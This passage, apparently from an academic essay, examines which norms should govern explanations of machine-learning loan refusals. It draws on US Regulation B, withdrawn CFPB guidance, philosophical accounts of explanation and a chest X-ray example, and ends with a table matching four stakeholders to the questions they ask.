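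If our applicant's lender were American, it could therefore comply by giving "debt in relation to income" and "length of employment" as its reasons. These wouldn't tell her what she would have needed to get the loan. The Court of Justice would probably require more, because they show which data the lender used but not how it used them. Writing "You did not reach the qualifying score" would be unlawful in the US, because Regulation B expressly calls such a statement insufficient. A letter that left out the branch manager's note would also violate Regulation B if the note was a principal reason.

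The commentary offers two ways of choosing the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. Suppose the loan model's two factors are the surplus, h1, and long service, h2, and the averages are as follows.

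| Compared with | Average h1 | Average h2 | She falls short on h1 by | She falls short on h2 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All applicants | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The reason for the refusal is her length of employment under the first method and mainly her debt relative to her income under the second. Both statements would be lawful, so the regulation leaves the choice of baseline to the lender, within limits.

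The commentary accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of these two. Shapley values qualify here if the lender treats h1 and h2 as the inputs and compares the applicant with one of the two groups. The score is the sum of h1 and h2, so the Shapley values equal her shortfalls with a minus sign. If the lender treats income and debt as separate inputs, it has to divide the surplus between them, and the commentary has no rule for this. The lender can avoid the division by giving a combined reason, since one of the regulation's sample forms includes "excessive obligations in relation to income".

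The local slope is riskier. It gives her years in the job a 0, so a lender that relied on it would leave out length of employment. Length of employment is the only principal reason by the first method but ranks last by a wide margin by the second, and the commentary doesn't define how similar the results must be. A lender that sent only a counterfactual about debt might also omit a principal reason, even though she could act on the counterfactual.

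### Withdrawn guidance and changing rules

The Bureau once addressed complex models directly. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defense. In a footnote, the Bureau added that lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and warned that validation may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, released in 2023 and published in the Federal Register the next year (CFPB, 2024), covered lenders that tick a reason on a sample form even when it doesn't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

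The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The Bureau gave general reasons for the withdrawal. It wanted to issue guidance only where this would reduce the burden on companies, planned to enforce less, and considered guidance non-binding. It said that some of the documents went beyond the law but did not single out these two, and it left open the possibility of reissuing some of the guidance.

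The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B. The 2022 circular was based mostly on the regulation and its commentary, which both still require accurate reasons. A lender that can't identify why its model rejected an applicant therefore still risks violating the regulation, though it now has less official guidance on validating post-hoc explanations and less reason to expect the Bureau to check.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, suggests that the guidance has returned. It describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 one. The CFPB's own list of recent actions, in *Regulations and policy*, includes rules from 22 April and 1 May 2026 but no such circular. The column may have the wrong number and date, and a lender shouldn't rely on it without finding the circular itself.

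The rule of 22 April amended Regulation B. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Bureau's summary doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable under the Act for a practice that fell more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended it. A lawsuit against the rule was still in progress in August, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

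States can require more than federal law does. Liput lists Michigan, New York, California and Colorado as states that have introduced bills or issued guidance on AI, and sees these mostly as reminders of lenders' existing duties. Ballard Spahr reports that Illinois has gone further by enacting a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. A lender there may have to examine whether it refuses some groups more often than others.

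## Choosing a norm when the norms conflict

A lender that obeys the law may still be free to compare our applicant with Ruth or with Omar, and to write to her about her debt or about her years in the job. No single choice suits everyone who asks for an explanation, so many researchers would choose between norms based on the explanation's purpose.

### Fitting the explanation to an end

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) gives this advice a philosophical basis. Buchholz starts from means-end epistemology, which studies how people should pursue epistemic ends such as holding true beliefs. Its central principle is that someone with such an end ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. Explaining a model to somebody is an epistemic end because it changes what that person believes or understands. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual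 search are possible means to that end.

A description of the end must say what the explanation is about, who will receive it and what it is for. The more precise the description, the fewer methods remain. If our lender only wants to "explain the refusal", then Shapley values, a counterfactual and a printout of h1 and h2 would all qualify. The printout no longer qualifies if the explanation is about how the decision depends on the application and the recipient knows nothing about machine learning. If the goal is for the applicant to get a loan within a year, the advice to stay three more years in her job no longer qualifies either, and only the changes to her debt and income remain.

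Buchholz argues, against Zednik, that a person's role doesn't determine which explanation she needs, and so one applicant can need several norms. He also thinks that counterfactuals suit an applicant who wants to contest a decision but not one who wants to reverse it, because counterfactuals ignore causal relations, such as the one between the van and the income from deliveries.

That last verdict is too coarse because it applies to the method rather than the particular explanation. Bob had two counterfactuals for Alice. The one he disclosed got her the loan, and the one about her gender would have let her contest the refusal.

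The account also takes the ends as given. Its principle has the form "if you want this, do that", which a person can follow in pursuit of almost anything. Even truth is optional, since Buchholz uses "explanation" for whatever an explanation method produces, whether or not it deserves the name. He mentions that LIME's developers wanted to foster trust, and a flattering falsehood can do that. He could reply that a falsehood furthers no epistemic end. In his example, Anne wrongly thinks that a low salary cost her a loan, when the real cause was two transposed digits in her application. A falsehood would not help her, because she wants only true beliefs. But Buchholz chose that end for her, and a lender could choose a different one.

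### Whose purpose counts

Instrumental rationality concerns how people should pursue their own ends. When a bank explains a refusal, it chooses the means to the applicant's end, and the principle gives it no reason to serve an end that isn't its own. The bank may prefer to avoid complaints or to keep applicants from gaming its model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) addresses situations like this one, in which an explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. Buchholz mentions their point in a footnote, but his description of an end doesn't include the provider.

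A bank can exploit this gap by defining the applicant's purpose to suit itself. Suppose it declares in its policy that refused applicants want to know how to qualify next time. If it would rather not lend to our applicant soon, it can advise her to stay in her job, and the advice serves the declared purpose. The bank that uses a language model could also send her sound advice about her finances without mentioning the branch manager's note.

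Asking the applicant what she wants would prevent the crudest abuses, but what she wants depends partly on what she knows. Alice had no reason to contest her refusal while she didn't know that her gender had made a difference. The bank therefore can't settle the purpose of the explanation before deciding what to disclose, because the disclosure may change the purpose. An applicant needs to know at least the main factors behind a refusal before she can tell whether she wants advice or wants to contest the decision.

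### Values that an epistemic end leaves out

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects to frameworks, such as Zednik's, that match explanation methods to what each stakeholder needs to know. She thinks they leave out the social and ethical values by which people also judge explanations. Her example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Suppose the algorithm uses gender as a feature, and the explanation for Nora's rejection is that she is a woman. The explanation is true and Nora understands it, but Kasirzadeh says it is still not a good explanation because the system should not have used gender.

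Marking an explanation down for citing an unacceptable factor confuses the explanation with the decision. Being a woman is a bad reason to reject Nora, but if that is why the algorithm rejected her, she needs to be told. A norm that penalized that explanation would give the employer an excuse to send her a more acceptable explanation instead.

Kasirzadeh's wider point about which questions people get to ask still holds. She distinguishes six kinds of explanation. Three deal with the features of a case, through correlations, causes or comparisons with similar cases, and most explanation methods produce these. The other three deal with design: the training data, the choice and measurement of the features, and the mathematics of the learning method, including what it optimises. She cites a study of a system for allocating health care whose designers used the predicted cost of patients' care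 to measure how much they would benefit, with unjust results for Black patients. An attribution for one patient would list her features but would not show the decision to measure benefit by cost. Our lender's decision to ignore the first two years in a job can be questioned in the same way.

Buchholz's means-end account partly answers this. It allows goals that aren't epistemic, such as contesting a decision, so one can add fairness to the goals and the training data to the topics. But if neither the lender nor the applicant asks about the training data, the account gives nobody a reason to explain it. Kasirzadeh would therefore let ethicists, social scientists and policy makers ask too, at least where a decision has serious consequences. She accepts that software for sorting pictures of dogs by breed needs less scrutiny. Her framework shows where values enter, but not which should take priority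 when they conflict.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that people most need an explanation of the model. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that a right to a justification is what matters to people subject to automated decisions. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease, because the blood service will test him for it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

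Babic and colleagues argue that methods like LIME and SHAP are supposed to give the motivating reasons behind a model's output but don't, because they fit a simple account to the output afterwards. People can give normative reasons without examining the model's internals. Babic and colleagues conclude that a model can deserve trust if it is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can readily understand it. Their abstract leaves out "reliable", but the argument depends on it. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol in this way because it has been used for a long time, tested in trials and approved by regulators, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain.

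They apply this to Tom, a Black patient whom an algorithm has ranked 57th in a queue for kidneys. The queue has 50 Black patients, all young and otherwise healthy, and 50 White patients, all in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm has put every White patient ahead of every Black one. To justify Tom's place, somebody would have to cite factors such as his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the years he could expect to gain, while respecting the principle that race must not count. It is hard to see how anyone could do that here, and one can conclude this from the queue alone.

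Our lender's justification would have a factual part and a moral part. The lender would show that people who score 1 often fail to repay, and would argue that it is fair to refuse them for that reason. It would also have to defend not counting the first two years in a job. An advantage of requiring a justification, as Babic and colleagues say, is that the decision maker has to commit to something that others can criticise.

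However, people often have to know how a decision was made before they can judge whether it was justified. Babic and colleagues themselves imagine an algorithm for allocating donated organs that is transparent and otherwise fair, but lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system needn't lead to trust. The example also shows that people who didn't understand the system might keep trusting it when they shouldn't.

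Their main analogy has a similar weakness. They point out that a US appeal court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't ask what really moved her. But they admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter. The branch manager's note is comparable to a bribe. Our applicant's finances might justify a refusal. If the model actually refused her because of the note, the bank could still write an excellent justification that refers only to her finances, and nobody could discover the real reason from it.

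Babic and colleagues identify a further question, whether the decision was right, and no account of how a model works can answer it by itself. The older questions remain, because a justification wouldn't tell our applicant how to get the loan or the engineer which weight to change.

### One norm, many norms or a shared minimum

Because explanations serve so many purposes, a single norm for everybody would have clear advantages. The best argument for one, suggested by a remark of Räz's, is that a full account of the function a model computes entails every counterfactual about it, so anybody who has that account doesn't need separate counterfactuals. From our loan model's formula, one can work out all the changes that would have got our applicant the loan, and her Shapley values for any baseline. If the lender also discloses the hidden units, one can predict the result of any swap between two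 runs. Always requiring the full mechanism would stop a bank from disclosing only the part it likes, and Rudin's interpretable models would make this requirement practical for more than toy examples.

But an applicant who can't follow the formula won't benefit from the answers it implies, and nobody could understand the formula for a large network. Some answers also don't follow from the mechanism. It doesn't contain a baseline, and it doesn't show whether borrowers who score 1 tend to repay, whether our applicant can sell her van without losing income, or whether it is right to refuse her.

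Pluralists would use a different norm for each purpose. In their favour, a correct counterfactual shouldn't be faulted for not describing a circuit, and it makes little sense to require a lender to trace a network's computation for someone who wants to know how much debt to repay. Zednik holds that many kinds of explanation are equally legitimate, though not equally useful to everybody. Pluralists can also use methods that serve only one purpose, which a single demanding norm would exclude.

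Räz is a pluralist too, but he sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations. If the person who asks may freely decide whether an answer is adequate, its adequacy could depend on her mood. And if an explanation needn't fit the facts, it may provide only a feeling of understanding. He hopes people will identify a limited set of reasonable questions about models, with a limited set of acceptable answers to each, but he admits that nobody has done so yet.

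A third position is that explanations must meet a minimum standard of truth for every audience but may otherwise vary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends that a provider link the version for each audience to one shared body of evidence and preserve the assumptions and disagreements. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) separates the truthfulness of an explanation from its actionability, and suggests making an explanation easier to follow by giving up completeness rather than fidelity. Under this rule, our lender may leave h1 and h2 out of its letter, but it may not write that her years in the job made no difference.

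The minimum has to require more than truth, because a letter that compares our applicant only with Omar contains nothing false. The lender should also state the comparison or range on which its claims depend, and name the main factors so that the applicant can decide what to do about the refusal. Which factors are the main ones also depends on the comparison, so the lender, or preferably a regulator, would have to choose the comparison before seeing individual cases. What the lender tells one applicant must also be consistent with what it tells the others.

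This minimum can allow useful falsehoods, such as idealizations, if the lender labels them. For example, the lender could truthfully say that the straight line fitted to our applicant's scores from 0 to 4 years in the job is never off by more than 0.6 of a point. But Räz notes that people who reuse an idealized explanation often drop its label. He also points out that simplified explanations mislead laypeople if they hide what they leave out and overwhelm them if they list it all. Having an expert explain the omissions to each person would solve this, but it would be expensive.

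A pluralist can reply that the minimum requires almost nothing, since an applicant needs truth about the model's outputs and an engineer needs truth about its steps. The question does determine which claims an explanation has to make, but the minimum still excludes some explanations that would serve a purpose, such as a reassuring falsehood for a bank that wants fewer complaints. That makes it better than pluralism without limits. It is also better than the single norm, because it doesn't require anyone to read a trace.

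### A doctor, a patient and a chest X-ray

Medicine is a good test of the shared minimum because a doctor and her patient may need different explanations of the same result. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) write in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that clinicians need enough causal detail to justify an intervention, while patients need a clear narrative that relates their symptoms to understandable causes.

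Suppose a model classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia. Mattioli and Pelillo argue that a heatmap marking the region that mattered gives a physician only a correlation between that region and the output, and can increase her confidence even when it is unfaithful to the model. They prefer a system that alters the X-ray just enough for the model to classify it differently. The physician can then compare the two images to see whether the change involves a plausible sign of pneumonia or something irrelevant, such as a tube on the patient's chest.

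The altered image is still not a reason to prescribe antibiotics, because changing a patch of the picture changes the model's output, and treatment has to change something in the patient's lungs. The doctor needs other evidence for that decision, such as her symptoms and blood tests. The system's user study also can't show how well the images serve doctors, because its participants weren't medical experts.

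The patient can't act on an altered X-ray, and she probably wants to know what is wrong with her and what happens next. Her doctor might say, "You have a fever and a cough, and the X-ray shows a cloudy area in your left lung, so we think it is an infection." The minimum allows the doctor to leave out nearly everything about the model, as this does, but not to say that the computer had found bacteria, since the model only classified an image.

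Researchers have tried to automate this kind of retelling. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a system that takes one local explanation of a medical prediction as fixed evidence. Language models then write it up for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist, and check the text against the evidence. Evaluators preferred the system's texts for patients and clinicians to all the alternatives, but for data scientists a single prompt that specified the audience did better. The evidence consists of SHAP values, so a text that reports them faithfully can pass the check and still mislead its reader if their baseline doesn't suit her question.

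### Four people and one refusal

The same approach works for the four people around our applicant's refusal. The table uses results from earlier sections.

| Who asks | Question | Answer | How to check it | What would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have got me the loan? | 20,000 euros less debt, 20,000 more income or three more years in the job | Run the altered applications | A slope of 0 for years in the job |
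| Loan officer | Which facts should I verify before I follow the score? | Compared with Ruth: income −1, debt −2, years −2 | The numbers add up to −5, and Ruth is a typical successful applicant | A comparison with Omar, if few customers are like him |
| Examiner | Does the model treat some group unfairly? | The pattern of decisions over many applicants, including the lack of credit for the first two years | Compare refusals and repayments across groups | Our applicant's counterfactual |
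| Developer | Which weights must I halve to make the surplus count half as much? | The weight on h1, or those on p and q in the twin | Swap values between runs, with a recipient whose debt exceeds her income | Any account of the outputs alone |

The loan officer's row applies when she trusts the score in general and only wants to catch errors in this file. If she doubts the score itself, she needs the lender's repayment records, which no attribution can replace.

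The applicant's row follows the recourse tradition. Zednik would instead tell her which regularity among borrowers the model has learned. Suppose that 30 of 100 earlier borrowers with a score of 1 fell behind on their payments, compared with 8 of 100 with a score of 3. The lender could then tell her that people with her small surplus and short time in the job fell behind nearly four times as often as those with a score of 3.

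Either answer can change while the other stays the same. If only 8 of the 100 borrowers with a score of 1 had fallen behind, the lender would have no regularity to cite, but repaying 20,000 euros would still get her the loan. If the lender raised the pass mark from 3 to 4, the regularity would be the same, but she would have to repay all 30,000 euros. She needs the regularity to dispute whether the lender should refuse people like her, and the reversing change to plan her next application. If she only asks, "Why did you refuse me?", the lender can't tell which she wants. It could ask her or send both, which takes two sentences.

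These cases suggest that which norm applies depends on the question someone asks about a model, not on the model itself. All four people ask about one model, yet an answer that passes the applicant's test can fail the developer's. The applicant's question has the same norm, and even the same answer, at both lenders, although the twin has different parts. The model does affect which norms anyone can meet. A developer working on a large network may be unable to find which weights carry some quantity, and she should then report that instead of offering a counterfactual as if it answered her question.

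Separating the questions removes much of the apparent conflict between norms, because the four answers in the table are compatible. But conflicts between people remain. The applicant wants to know how to get a loan, and the lender may still fear that she will game its model. Neither the means-end account nor the shared minimum settles how much the lender may withhold for that reason, so a legislator, regulator or court has to decide.
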